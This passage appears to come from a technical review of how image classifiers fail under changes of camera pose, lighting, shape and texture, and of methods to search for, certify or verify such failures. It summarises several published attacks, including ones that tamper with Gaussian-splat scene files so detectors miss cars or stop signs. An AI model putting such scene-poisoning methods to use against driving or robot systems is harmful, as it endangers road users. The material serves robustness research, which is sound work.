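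Liu and colleagues left the edge term out. The omission makes no difference when they change the lighting, because light doesn't move an object's outline, and they considered the term negligible for very small changes of shape. Without the term, however, they couldn't search over pose, and they left "adversarial poses" to future work.

### Changes too small to notice

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, compared attacks on the scene with attacks on pixels under the same limit. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to recognise renderings of 55 kinds of object. They then chose 233 images that both networks labelled correctly and on which ResNet-34 was especially confident. The camera and the object stayed fixed. Each attack could take up to 120 small steps and change any colour value by at most 18 of its 255 levels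 from the original.

The table gives the share of successful attacks. The figures in brackets are the average size of the change to the image, in thousandths of the full colour range.

| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% (5.7) | 99.6% (5.1) |
| Surface normals | 89.3% (10.8) | 88.4% (9.3) |
| Illumination | 29.6% (25.8) | 14.2% (29.3) |
| Material | 18.9% (25.8) | 3.4% (55.2) |
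| Normals, illumination and material together | 94.4% (18.1) | 94.9% (16.4) |

Zeng and colleagues concluded that physical parameters are harder to attack than pixels. This was expected, because a pixel attack can produce any image that a scene change can produce within the limit, so with perfect searches it could never do worse. The experiment measures the size of the gap, which depends heavily on how many numbers the attack controls and how local their effects are. The normals formed a map with one direction for every pixel, so attacking them was close to attacking pixels. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) object in *MeshAdv* that changing such a map from one fixed view may produce shapes that no solid object could have. The results for illumination and material are therefore the better guide to physical changes, and those attacks mostly failed.

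They may have failed partly because the search was weak. In the attacks on ResNet-34, the limit cut back an average of 1.6 pixels per image for illumination and none for material, out of about 200,000. The attacks on material thus used all their steps well before reaching the limit. The 3.4% success rate came from 120 small steps, and larger changes within the limit might have fooled the network more often.

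Zeng and colleagues also worked in reverse, taking successful pixel attacks on AlexNet and looking for normals, lighting and material that would render to the same image. AlexNet kept the wrong label for only eight of the resulting renders and gave the correct label for most of the others. A typical pixel attack evidently has no close counterpart among these scene changes, or at least none that their optimiser could find.

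Their differentiable renderer could not handle rotation or movement, so they switched to Blender, an ordinary 3D program, and estimated the gradients by finite differences. The search now adjusted 14 numbers, five for light and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. A penalty on visible change replaced the fixed limit. Of 102 images, the search fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on six, while pixel attacks with the same number of steps fooled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102. In one example, rotating the object had little effect by itself, but adding the rotation to a colour change lowered the probability of the right label by 26 percentage points.

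The results were similar for a program that answers questions about rendered scenes, such as how many objects have a certain property. In Blender, after 500 steps, scene changes led to a wrong answer in 22 of 100 scenes and pixel changes did so in 66. Many of the 22 came from recolouring the object being asked about, which could make the new answer true. Zeng and colleagues inspected the images and judged the colour changes too small for that.

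### Why poses had looked so much easier

Zeng and colleagues had low success rates in Blender, while Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 misclassified 97% of random poses. These results are compatible because Alcorn and colleagues did not limit how different a pose could look from a recognisable one. Even starting from a pose that the network classified correctly, it typically took a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees to cause an error, and a penalty on pixel changes strongly discourages rotations that large.

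The starting points differed too. Zeng and colleagues began with the images on which the networks were most confident, while many of Alcorn and colleagues' correct poses were odd ones that the network barely recognised. The two experiments suggest that networks usually still classify a clear, ordinary view correctly after changes too slight to see, but that errors become common with larger changes. The larger changes matter more for a camera on a road, because buses and the sun move visibly.

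### Light and shape with a looser limit

Liu and colleagues allowed visible changes as long as the scene still looked natural. They described the light with 147 spherical-harmonic coefficients, 49 for each of three colours, and started from lighting measured in a real place. The classifier ResNet-101 recognised a T-shirt in one of their renderings with 86% confidence. After the attack on the lighting, its top label was "miniskirt" at 28%, with "T-shirt" at 21%. An attack usually took a few seconds and fewer than ten steps. Speed mattered because they also wanted to use the images for training.

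An error that depends on one exact camera position matters little in practice, so they also added up the loss over several cameras and followed the gradient of the sum. To test the result, they sampled 500 correctly classified views of a shape, ran the attack on some of them and measured how often it worked from the others. Lighting tuned for one view worked from 29.4% of unseen views, and lighting tuned for five views worked from 64.2%. For changes of shape, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%. Lighting probably transfers better because it alters the look of the whole object, while a slight dent matters mainly from views where its shading is visible.

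The 147 numbers can still describe light that no sky produces, so Liu and colleagues also tried a daylight model with three parameters, two for the direction of the sun and one for the haziness of the air. They still found errors, but with more difficulty, and they showed examples without giving a success rate. The three-parameter search is closer to what a tester would want, because a tester can wait for a given sun position and a hazy day.

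To alter an object's shape, they divided its surface finely enough to have more than 10,000 movable points. Small shifts in these points made the classifier label a banana a "slug". They also gave each camera its own target label to produce a jaguar that was classified as a cat from one side and a dog from another.

Errors often carried over to other networks. In 5,000 attacks on ResNet, the altered light also fooled DenseNet in 43.5% of cases and AlexNet in 81.2%, while the altered shapes fooled them in 40.1% and 70.3%. The comparison omits how often those networks mislabel the unaltered objects, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attacks caused.

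The renderer is a bigger worry. It assumes matte surfaces and distant lamps, and it follows light only from the lamp to the surface to the camera, so objects cast no shadows and reflect no light onto each other. A real lamp that lit a T-shirt strongly from one side would also cast shadows in its folds, which might change the classifier's answer again. Xiao and colleagues similarly complain that a custom-built renderer makes it hard to tell whether a weakness comes from the object or from the renderer.

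### Shapes that survive a better renderer

Xiao and colleagues tested this directly. They took plain, uniformly coloured models of seven kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, chairs and bottles, and rendered each kind with 72 combinations of camera and light. They kept only combinations for which the classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, were right every time. Then they moved the points of the surface to get each object classified as each of the other six kinds. Their loss had two parts:

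loss = (distance from the wrong label) + λ × Σ ‖Δv_i − Δv_j‖².

Here Δv_i is the movement of point i, and the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring points i and j. The second term keeps neighbours moving together so that the surface stays smooth, and λ sets the weight of that term.

In the simple renderer, Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, the attack reached the chosen label at least 98.6% of the time, even for the hardest target labels. The largest movements were at sharply curved parts near the camera, where a small shift changes the shading most.

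In 3,820 trials, 49 participants saw one of the images for two seconds and then chose between the true label and the wrong one. They chose correctly 99.29% of the time. Choosing between two options, such as aeroplane and bicycle, is easy, but the result rules out the main concern, that the attack had turned one object into the other.

Next, Xiao and colleagues rendered the altered shapes with the same camera and lamps in Mitsuba, a slower renderer that produces photorealistic images by following light as it bounces between surfaces. The shapes still caused errors in 59.8% of cases for DenseNet and 60.9% for Inception-v3, but the classifiers hardly ever gave the wrong label that the attack had aimed for any more. With Inception-v3, the error rate ranged from 32.1% when that label was "chair" to 83.3% when it was "bicycle".

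So changing only the renderer removed about two fifths of the errors and nearly all control over which error occurred. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the attack, since an unaltered chair that the classifier recognised in the simple renderer could fail in Mitsuba too. Mitsuba also used the same 3D model and exactly known lamps. A photograph would differ in more ways, so probably fewer than 60% of these errors would survive in one.

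An attacker who prepares for the change of renderer can do better. In another test, Xiao and colleagues treated the camera and lighting of a Mitsuba scene as unknown. They estimated the camera position by matching the object's silhouette, then estimated the lighting with a model of five lamps and an even background glow. While altering the shape, they repeatedly shifted these estimates slightly at random so that the result would not depend on exact values. When they rendered an altered aeroplane in Mitsuba, the classifier labelled it "hammerhead", as intended. In an indoor scene, an altered rabbit model made the detector YOLOv3 miss a chair. These are single examples, but they suggest that the loss of control in the first test came partly from tuning each shape to one exact rendering. Varying the viewpoint helped in the same way. Shapes tuned on 15 views within a 15-degree range got the chosen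 label from 79% of new views in that range, compared with 48% for a 60-degree range.

Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, tried the same kind of transfer with surface textures, from the differentiable renderer PyTorch3D to the game engine Unity. Unity doesn't provide gradients for the scene, but the classifier's gradient for each pixel, which is the first factor of the chain rule, can still be computed from the rendered image. They used this gradient to find the parts of the texture that mattered most in Unity and altered only those parts in PyTorch3D. They report that the attacks transferred "to a certain extent".

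### Few searches over pose or light

Texture has since received most of the attention. In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey 28 works, 24 of them attacks. Fifteen of the attacks change texture, seven shape, five pose or position, two light and one the camera's settings, with some changing more than one of these. They attribute the preference for texture to the field's origins in flat images, and the neglect of light to a lack of tools that control it realistically across a whole scene. The two attacks on light, by Zeng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, were both more than five years old when the survey appeared.

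Even a count of five overstates how often researchers have followed gradients through a renderer to find a pose. The survey's examples include Alcorn and colleagues, whose 97% figure came from random sampling in an ordinary renderer, and Zeng and colleagues, who rotated their objects in Blender. Researchers have mostly used gradients in attacks that redesign an object, and have mostly searched for bad views of unaltered objects without them.

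Gaussian splatting could have changed this because its renderer is differentiable by design. It represents a scene as many coloured, semi-transparent blobs, which it fits to photographs by gradient descent. Each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, which lets the scene reproduce reflections. But the best-known attacks on such scenes in 2025 used these features to alter the scene itself.

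Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) present two attacks in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*. The first, CLOAK, tampers with the images from which the scene is built. They rendered a car from 210 angles, gave it a road texture in the 80 views from above and a stop-sign texture in 20 views from behind, and fitted the blobs to the mixture. The detector YOLOv8 then missed the car in 78 of the 80 overhead views but found it in 80 of the 110 normal ones. CLOAK uses no gradients from the detector. The second attack, DAGGER, passes the detector's gradients back through the renderer to the colours stored in the blobs. In 11 steps, it made the detector Faster R-CNN label a car "person" with more than 70% confidence.

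*ComplicitSplat*, a follow-up by Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), needs only a downloaded scene file. The attacker renders about 25 views from the chosen direction, uses an image generator to repaint the object in them, and refits the scene to the results. The refit also includes unaltered views from other directions, which keeps the change hidden from those directions. Across six detectors, cars repainted as grass escaped detection in 65% of the overhead views where they had previously been detected, and cars repainted as road in 51%. For stop signs repainted as clocks or footballs, the rates were 59% and 40%.

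These numbers are not comparable with those from a pose search, because the attacks change how objects look. Someone looking down at a car with the colour and texture of grass might miss it too, and a stop sign with a clock face painted over it is arguably a clock. The attacks threaten people who download scenes to train or test robots and driving systems. *ComplicitSplat* explicitly excludes physical objects. A search over viewpoints of an unaltered scene leaves the object as the original photographs recorded it, so anyone who doubts an error can photograph the object from the same spot to check.

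## Why mistakes lie near correct views, and what a failed search proves

In several of the experiments so far, the classifier labelled a view correctly but failed after a small turn or a slight change of light. One of the two main explanations is that the training photographs lack certain views. Consistent with this, Alcorn and colleagues found no training photographs that resembled their failing poses.

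Hamdi and Ghanem found another sign of it when they averaged the maps of confidence by camera angle over ten cups and several networks. They averaged to largely cancel out the quirks of individual networks and leave the effect of the shared training photographs. Confidence was still low at some angles, which suggested to them that ImageNet may lack cups seen from those angles. That inference is indirect, because every network may also fail when the handle and opening are out of sight.

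The other explanation predicts errors even where training covers the whole range of views. A network learns the boundary between classes from a finite number of examples, so it places the boundary slightly wrong. Theorists have shown for some simple kinds of data that, when each example consists of many numbers, most examples lie close to a true class boundary. A slight misplacement then leaves an error near almost every correct answer. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, call this the ground-truth boundary theory and tested whether it could hold for images of objects. If it does, adding photographs from neglected angles would fix errors caused by gaps in the training views but do little about errors caused by a misplaced boundary.

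### A search inside the training range

To rule out missing views, Madan and colleagues made their own training set of about 0.5 million images by rendering 40 3D models in each of 11 categories 1,000 times per model. Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faces, three for which way is up and one for the width of its view. Each scene has one to four lamps, each described by 11 numbers. The researchers drew all of these values at random from known ranges, so a view from below was as likely as a view from the side. Every object had the same plain material and the same background.

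They then trained seven networks on the images and searched the same ranges for errors with a method they call CMA-Search. It runs the evolution strategy that Hansen describes, starting from a view the network gets right and stopping at the first error. For the camera, it works as follows.

1. Draw a scene from the training distribution, render it and keep it only if the network labels it correctly. Use its ten camera parameters as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in all ten directions.
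2. Draw a batch of candidate cameras from this distribution, keeping to the ranges used in training.
3. Render each candidate and record the network's label and its probability.
4. If any label is wrong, return that camera and stop.
5. Otherwise, rank the candidates, with the lowest confidence in the right label first. Move the centre towards the top-ranked ones and stretch the distribution in the directions where they lie.
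6. Repeat from step 2, and give up after 15 rounds.

The lighting search does the same with the lamps' parameters. Madan and colleagues had also tried gradient descent through a differentiable renderer, but they had trouble finding errors that way with so few parameters to adjust.

CMA-Search found an error from 71% of the starting views that the network ResNet-18 classified correctly, with an average camera change of 1.83% of the available range. When it changed only the light, it found an error from 42% of them, with an average change of 6.52%. Closer errors may exist, since the search stops at the first error it finds.

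The camera search succeeded more often against less accurate networks. Three vision transformers, a newer type of network, labelled only 58 to 64% of fresh random images correctly, and the search succeeded against them from 85 or 86% of starting views. Two networks designed to tolerate shifts of the image had the highest accuracy, 80 and 82%, and the lowest success rates, 53 and 45%. ResNet-18 was in between on both measures, with 75% accuracy. A network that mislabels a quarter of random views will have many errors close to views it labels correctly, so the 71% success rate partly reflects the network's ordinary inaccuracy.

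The errors on random images showed no clear pattern by camera position, direction or tilt, as expected when no kind of view is missing from training. Madan and colleagues also ran the search on ImageNet photographs, using a program that generates slightly shifted views from a single picture. They show errors by ResNet-18 and by CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, but don't report how often the search succeeded. They acknowledge that the generated views may lie outside the range of ImageNet's photographs.

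### Errors in lists of numbers

Madan and colleagues have clearer evidence for the boundary theory from data without any objects. They generated lists of random numbers in two classes, with every number between −10 and 10 in the first class and between 20 and 40 in the second. A single number is enough to tell the classes apart, and the networks were more than 99% accurate on new lists. But unless the training set was very large, CMA-Search, now with up to 1,500 rounds, found an error from nearly every starting point, in a list that still belonged to one of the two classes.

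For example, suppose a network classifies lists of numbers by their average alone. With 20 numbers per list, averages in the first class scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so random lists almost never average more than 7. A network with its dividing line at 8 will pass any test of ordinary size, but it assigns a list of twenty 9s to the second class when it belongs to the first. With 500 numbers per list, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.26, and random lists give even less information about where the line should go.

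Networks became robust once the training set reached a certain size, but that size grew almost 100-fold when the lists went from 20 numbers to 100. With 500 numbers, 10 million training lists were not enough.

Madan and colleagues also mapped the networks' answers on a plane through a starting point and the error the search found from it. The errors formed one connected strip along the edge of the class. Isolated errors throughout the class would instead have suggested that the learned function had narrow spikes, which smoother training might remove.

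With the largest training sets, some networks were robust and others were not, although the set-up was the same. To find out why, Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 lists of 20 numbers, and changed one source of randomness at a time. Repeated searches on the same network found mistakes from 14% of starting points on average. The figure was 22% after retraining with the data in a different random order, and 8% after retraining on newly drawn data. But it was 99% when they changed the initialisation, the random weights a network starts training with. So a search that finds no mistakes in one network may still find them in another trained on the same data.

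### From lists to images

It is uncertain how far the results on lists carry over to images. On lists, networks with almost perfect scores had errors within reach of nearly every correct answer, but no image network in the study was close to perfect. The search on lists could also run for 100 times as many rounds, and its errors could lie anywhere within the class, even a long way from the starting point.

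The maps of the boundary have no counterpart for images either, because, as Madan and colleagues explain, the boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define. Moving the camera around a single object never crosses a true boundary, since a bus remains a bus from every view. The boundary would have to lie in the space of possible images, somewhere between the least bus-like view of a bus and the most bus-like view of a lorry. The camera search doesn't show whether its errors lie near that boundary.

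The experiment also did not remove missing views completely. Although the range of parameters had no gaps, a scene with one lamp has 21 parameters and a scene with four has 54, so 1,000 images per object leave most combinations far from any training image. Hamdi and Ghanem also found traps in ImageNet classifiers, where failures lie in the middle of confidently recognised views. These traps look more like spikes than like a strip along a boundary.

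Still, the image experiment shows that a classifier can make errors close to correct views even when its training covered every kind of view. It doesn't show how many of an ImageNet classifier's errors come from missing views, and both causes may contribute to errors in the same network.

### Growing a region of correct views

Hamdi and Ghanem's region-growing method looks for the views around a starting point in which a classifier stays correct. This avoids mapping the whole parameter space, which would take about 10^18 renders for eight parameters with 180 values each.

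In the simplest of their three versions, with one camera angle u and a range from a to b, each step moves the upper edge by an amount proportional to

f(b) − λ(b − a),

where f(b) is the network's confidence in the right label at the edge and λ sets a penalty on the width of the range. The edge moves outwards while the network is confident there, and it stops when the confidence has fallen to the size of the penalty. The lower edge follows the same rule in the other direction. Besides this version and the one that compares a region's border with its interior, a third also uses the gradient at the edges. Hamdi and Ghanem found that the simplest version usually gave smaller regions and sometimes missed a robust region altogether.

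These regions are useful for comparing networks, but they don't prove that the network is right everywhere inside them. A region can contain a small trap and still meet the definition, which requires only high average confidence and low variation. Checking only the corners can also miss a trap, and an edge that moves in steps can jump over a narrow one. The three versions found different regions from the same starting points, so Hamdi and Ghanem reported the average of their sizes.

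### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a tester draws n scenes independently at random and the classifier gets all of them right. If it fails on a share p of such scenes, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

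For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 correct answers, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If it were higher, 1,000 correct answers in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

The bound applies only to the distribution the scenes were sampled from, so results on a thousand uniformly random poses are weak evidence of how often a model would fail on a road. A failure rate of 0.3% also isn't necessarily low. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 1,800 a minute, and a model that failed on 0.3% of them would give about five wrong answers.

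Such a test can easily miss rare failures. In the example by Shu and colleagues, about one image in a million shows a baby in front of the car. A thousand random images would have only a 0.1% chance of including the baby. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million random tests without a failure, so people who test driving systems use special sampling methods to estimate how often rare failures occur.

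The rule of three doesn't apply to the steps of a guided search, because each candidate depends on the ones before it. Suppose a classifier fails on a bus at every yaw between 200 and 236 degrees, a tenth of the full circle. The probability that 300 random angles all miss this range is 0.9^300, or about 2 in 100 trillion. But a guided search that starts at 40 degrees and gets stuck on a local peak of the loss at 45 degrees can spend all 300 renders between 35 and 55 degrees. Someone who applied the rule with n = 300 would conclude that the failure rate was below 1%, when it is 10%.

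A tester can apply the rule to whole searches if they run independently from random starting points. If n such searches all fail, the share of starting points from which this method finds an error is probably below 3/n. Madan and colleagues used 20 starting images for each measurement on rendered objects, so even if every search had failed, the result would have shown only that this share was probably below about 14%.

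A better method might still find errors where this one failed. Earlier gradient-based searches over the same kind of number lists worked only when each list had more than 60 numbers. With 20 numbers, those searches would have made the network look safe, while CMA-Search found errors from nearly every starting point. A search can therefore fail because the method is weak or because the classifier is robust, and a failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the same method has found errors in comparable networks.

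### Guarantees for a moving camera

Guaranteeing that a classifier is right throughout a range of views requires a limit on how much its output can change between the views tested. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) obtains such a limit by altering the classifier. The smoothed classifier takes images from many camera positions scattered around the actual one, averages the network's probabilities over them and returns the label with the highest average. If the camera moves slightly, the distribution of positions moves with it but largely overlaps the old one, so the averages can't change much.

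For motion along or around one axis, the label is certain to stay the same if

size of the motion < (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here σ is the spread of the cloud, p_A is a lower bound on the top label's average probability, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's average probability. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With invented values of σ = 10 cm, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the guarantee extends to 12.8 cm. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it extends to 8.4 cm.

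Hu and colleagues tested the method in MetaRoom, a simulated 3-by-3-metre room with one of 20 objects on a table. The results table covers ResNet-50 on 120 test views. For each kind of motion, they had trained the network with random motion of that kind.

| Camera motion | Range | Correct without motion | Correct at all five sampled positions | Guaranteed correct over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
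| Forwards or backwards | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 99.2% | 96.7% |

The accuracy under the worst motion in the range lies between the last two columns, since five samples can miss an error and the guarantee is conservative. For sideways motion, the two columns differ by almost 12 percentage points.

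These guarantees require a dense 3D scan of the whole room and 1,000 projected images for every test view. They also hold only with 99% confidence, because Hu and colleagues estimate the average probabilities by sampling. The statistics are sound here, since the draws are independent and come from a known distribution. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs images from positions where the real camera isn't. In a test on a real robot arm, Hu and colleagues measured accuracy at ten sampled positions and gave no guarantee.

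The same group reduced the computation needed in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) by adding the random variation to the pixels instead of the camera's position. They could then guarantee about 80% accuracy using 30% of the projected images.

Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025) extended smoothing to object poses in *COMMIT*. They rotated or shifted the car ahead in the driving simulator CARLA and tested detectors that combine a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. In all 62 scenarios, they could guarantee that the best system would detect the car with at least 80% confidence at any rotation in the range they set, but they could guarantee a reasonably accurate box around the car in only 53% of them. Their proof divides the range of poses into tiny intervals and assumes that no pose inside an interval changes the sensor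 data more than the poses at its ends do. They checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it, which leaves a small gap similar to the one left by checking only the corners of a region.

### Proofs without sampling

A guarantee based on sampling can occasionally be false, so *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) proposed strict proofs. So far, such proofs cover much smaller motions or much simpler scenes. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems based on MetaRoom in which the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Hu and colleagues' range of 10 cm is 10,000 times as large as that movement. The images in these problems measure 32 by 56 pixels, and the networks have only a few layers.

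Computing time is a large part of the difficulty. Ladner and colleagues also report a trial of the competition's winning program on 60,000 problems about small pixel changes. The six networks involved had been trained in a way meant to make such proofs possible, yet the program exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 2,994 of them.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, proved results for larger motions by restricting themselves to flat scenes, such as a traffic sign or a runway. For a flat scene, an exact formula gives the brightness of each pixel as the camera moves. The method encloses this brightness between straight lines and then has to show that the curve doesn't cross them anywhere between the points it has checked. If a function J can change by at most L per degree, then between two angles u and v it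 can never exceed

[J(u) + J(v)]/2 + L × |v − u|/2.

Suppose J measures how far the curve crosses a line, and J is −0.10 and −0.12 at two angles one degree apart. If J can change by at most L = 0.05 per degree, it can't exceed −0.085 between those angles, so the curve doesn't cross the line there. A pose search has no such L for the classifier's confidence, which can drop sharply after a small turn, as it did for Hamdi and Ghanem's teapot.

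A second program then tries to prove that the network gives the same label for every image within the bounds. For networks that read handwritten digits, it succeeded on 76% of images for yaw angles of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. For traffic signs it succeeded on none at 5 degrees, and many attempts ran out of time. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible. They proved it correct on 16% of images for camera shifts of up to 10 cm, and on 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree.

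Despite these low figures, the runway classifier may still be correct on the other images. The bounds treat each pixel separately, so they also include images that no camera position would produce, and one of those may block the proof. A failed proof, like a failed search, therefore leaves open whether an error exists.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds of this kind for scenes with depth. Given a Gaussian splatting scene and a continuous range of camera positions and rotations, its program calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, even in scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. These bounds apply only to images, so a guarantee about a classifier requires passing them to a program like the one Durand and colleagues used. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends verification from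 a network's labels to a robot's actions. In all this work, the guarantee covers only what the scene model contains, so it excludes glare from a real window if the blobs don't reproduce it.

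## Experiments that check rendered mistakes against photographs

The most direct way to check a rendered mistake is to photograph the real object from the same viewpoint, but this check has two problems. First, the search looks for any image that the network gets wrong, and a rendering flaw such as a blurred edge or a missing reflection can cause an error just as an odd angle can. The search may therefore move towards viewpoints where the rendering is least accurate. Second, nobody can hold a phone at exactly the computed position and angle, so an error that occurs at one precise viewpoint will probably not appear in the photograph.

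Leclerc and colleagues avoided most of this in their studio by modelling the room beforehand and using an overlay to line up each photograph, but they needed a good 3D model of every object. Two later methods, ViewFool and AdvDreamer, start from photographs instead.

### Fitting a scene to photographs

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, take about 100 pictures of an object from different sides and fit a neural radiance field, or NeRF, to them. A NeRF is a simple neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density τ. The density is zero in empty air and high where there is something solid. To colour a pixel, the renderer follows a straight ray from the camera through that pixel, asks the network about a series of points along the ray and blends the answers:

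pixel = Σ T_i × α_i × c_i, where α_i = 1 − exp(−τ_i δ_i).

Here δ_i is the distance from point i to the next one, and α_i is the opacity of that short stretch of the ray. T_i is the share of light that gets through everything in front of point i, which is the product of (1 − α) over the earlier points. For example, a ray might cross empty air, then a faint haze with opacity 0.25 and brightness 0.8, and then hit a solid surface with brightness 0.2. The pixel's brightness is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. If the haze is an error in the fit, a photograph of the real scene would show 0.2.

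Fitting the NeRF means adjusting the network to minimize the sum of squared differences between its rendered pixels and those of the photographs. This requires the camera's position for each photograph. The fitted NeRF can then render the object from viewpoints that nobody photographed.

Six numbers describe the viewpoint, three for the camera's rotation and three for its shift. Dong and colleagues let the yaw vary over the full circle, the second angle over 60 degrees and the third over 140. The camera started at a distance of 4 units and could shift by at most half a unit along two axes and one unit along the third. These limits were meant to keep the object recognisable.

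### Searching for a region instead of a point

ViewFool's answer to both problems is to look for a whole region of bad viewpoints. It adjusts a probability distribution p over the viewpoints v and tries to

maximise E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ × H(p).

The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from p. The second is the entropy of p, H(p) = −E[log p(v)], which increases as p spreads out. Without the entropy term, p would shrink towards the worst viewpoint, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The weight λ sets how much average loss is traded for more spread.

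A wide region of viewpoints clearly helps with camera placement, since a photograph taken slightly off target still falls inside it. Dong and colleagues argue that it also helps with rendering errors, because a chance flaw is unlikely to fool the network from many viewpoints. This argument is convincing for flaws that appear only from some angles, but less so for flaws that persist across viewpoints, such as a permanent haze or a texture that the NeRF has smoothed away.

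The distribution is a bell curve with a centre μ and a width σ for each of the six numbers. A squashing function, the hyperbolic tangent, keeps every draw within the limits. In each step, the program draws 50 random offsets ε from a standard bell curve, renders the viewpoints at μ + σε and records their losses. It then estimates the slope for the centre as

slope ≈ average of L × σ × ε.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and there are two draws, one with an offset of +1 and a loss of 2.0, the other with an offset of −1 and a loss of 0.5. The average is (2.0 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.375, so the centre moves in the positive direction, where the loss was higher. A similar estimate widens the curve if distant draws produce higher losses than near ones, and the entropy term also favours a wider curve. A hundred update steps take 5,000 renders per object.

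This procedure is a kind of evolution strategy and needs no gradients from the renderer. A NeRF is differentiable from end to end, but passing gradients back through it takes too much memory. A picture of 400 by 400 pixels with 128 points on each ray requires more than 20 million evaluations of the network, and the intermediate results of all of them would have to be kept at the same time. Dong and colleagues found that this would need more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Without gradients, the program can render the picture in pieces and discard the intermediate results for each piece once it has the colours. The search also needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs.

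### What the 100-object test compares

The main experiment used 100 objects, such as a hot dog, a forklift and a street sign, and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the share of images each classifier got wrong. "Best viewpoint" means the centre of the distribution the search found.

| Classifier and search | Many viewpoints, NeRF image | Best viewpoint, NeRF image | Best viewpoint, reference image |
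|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random viewpoints | 54.0% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, no entropy term | 92.0% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50, λ = 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, random viewpoints | 47.5% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16, no entropy term | 85.0% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 92% | 88% |

The images in the last column that Dong and colleagues call "real" are ordinary renderings of the original 3D models, not photographs. The 100 objects are synthetic models bought or downloaded from an online library. The column therefore shows how many errors remain when the NeRF is replaced by the model it imitates. This tests for flaws in the NeRF, but not for anything that both renderings share and a photograph lacks.

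Most of the errors persist in that test. The entropy term also seems to help, but with 100 objects each percentage point is one object, so the difference between 87% and 91% could easily be due to chance. The 11-point difference for ViT-B/16 is stronger evidence that the term helps.

Errors were much less likely to persist under better rendering when the camera could only shift and not turn. With the entropy term, ResNet-50 failed on 67% of the NeRF images and 46% of the reference images, and ViT-B/16 failed on 59% and 32%. So at least 21 of every 67 ResNet-50 failures and 27 of every 59 ViT-B/16 failures disappeared with the better rendering. The entropy term slightly widened the gap here rather than narrowing it. Errors probably persisted less often because a small shift from an ordinary angle only just confuses the network, so a minor rendering flaw can decide the answer, whereas an extreme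 angle can confuse it without such a flaw.

These error rates include objects that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of the pictures used to fit the NeRFs, which showed the objects from all over the upper hemisphere, and ViT-B/16 misclassified about 21%. Both error rates rose to around half with random viewpoints within the search limits, and the search added about another 35 percentage points.

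The entropy term widened the region. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the yaw rose from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, while the error rate within the region fell by only about three points. Because these errors persist over tens of degrees, unlike those in the narrow regions that Hamdi and Ghanem mapped, a person with a phone has a fair chance of reproducing them.

### Phone photographs of real objects

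After the synthetic test, Dong and colleagues photographed eight physical objects 100 times each with a hand-held phone: two warplanes, a school bus, a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe, an orange and a French loaf. Each object sat on white paper to keep the background simple, so the bus and the planes were evidently toys. The researchers fitted a NeRF to each set of photographs and searched for viewpoints that fooled ResNet-50. Then they filmed each object from around the best viewpoint and took 100 frames from the video.

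ResNet-50 misclassified every frame for one of the warplanes, the bus, the keyboard and the shoe. It misclassified 99% of frames for the loaf, 95% for the pineapple and 81% for the other warplane. It made no errors on the orange, as one would expect for an object that looks the same from every side.

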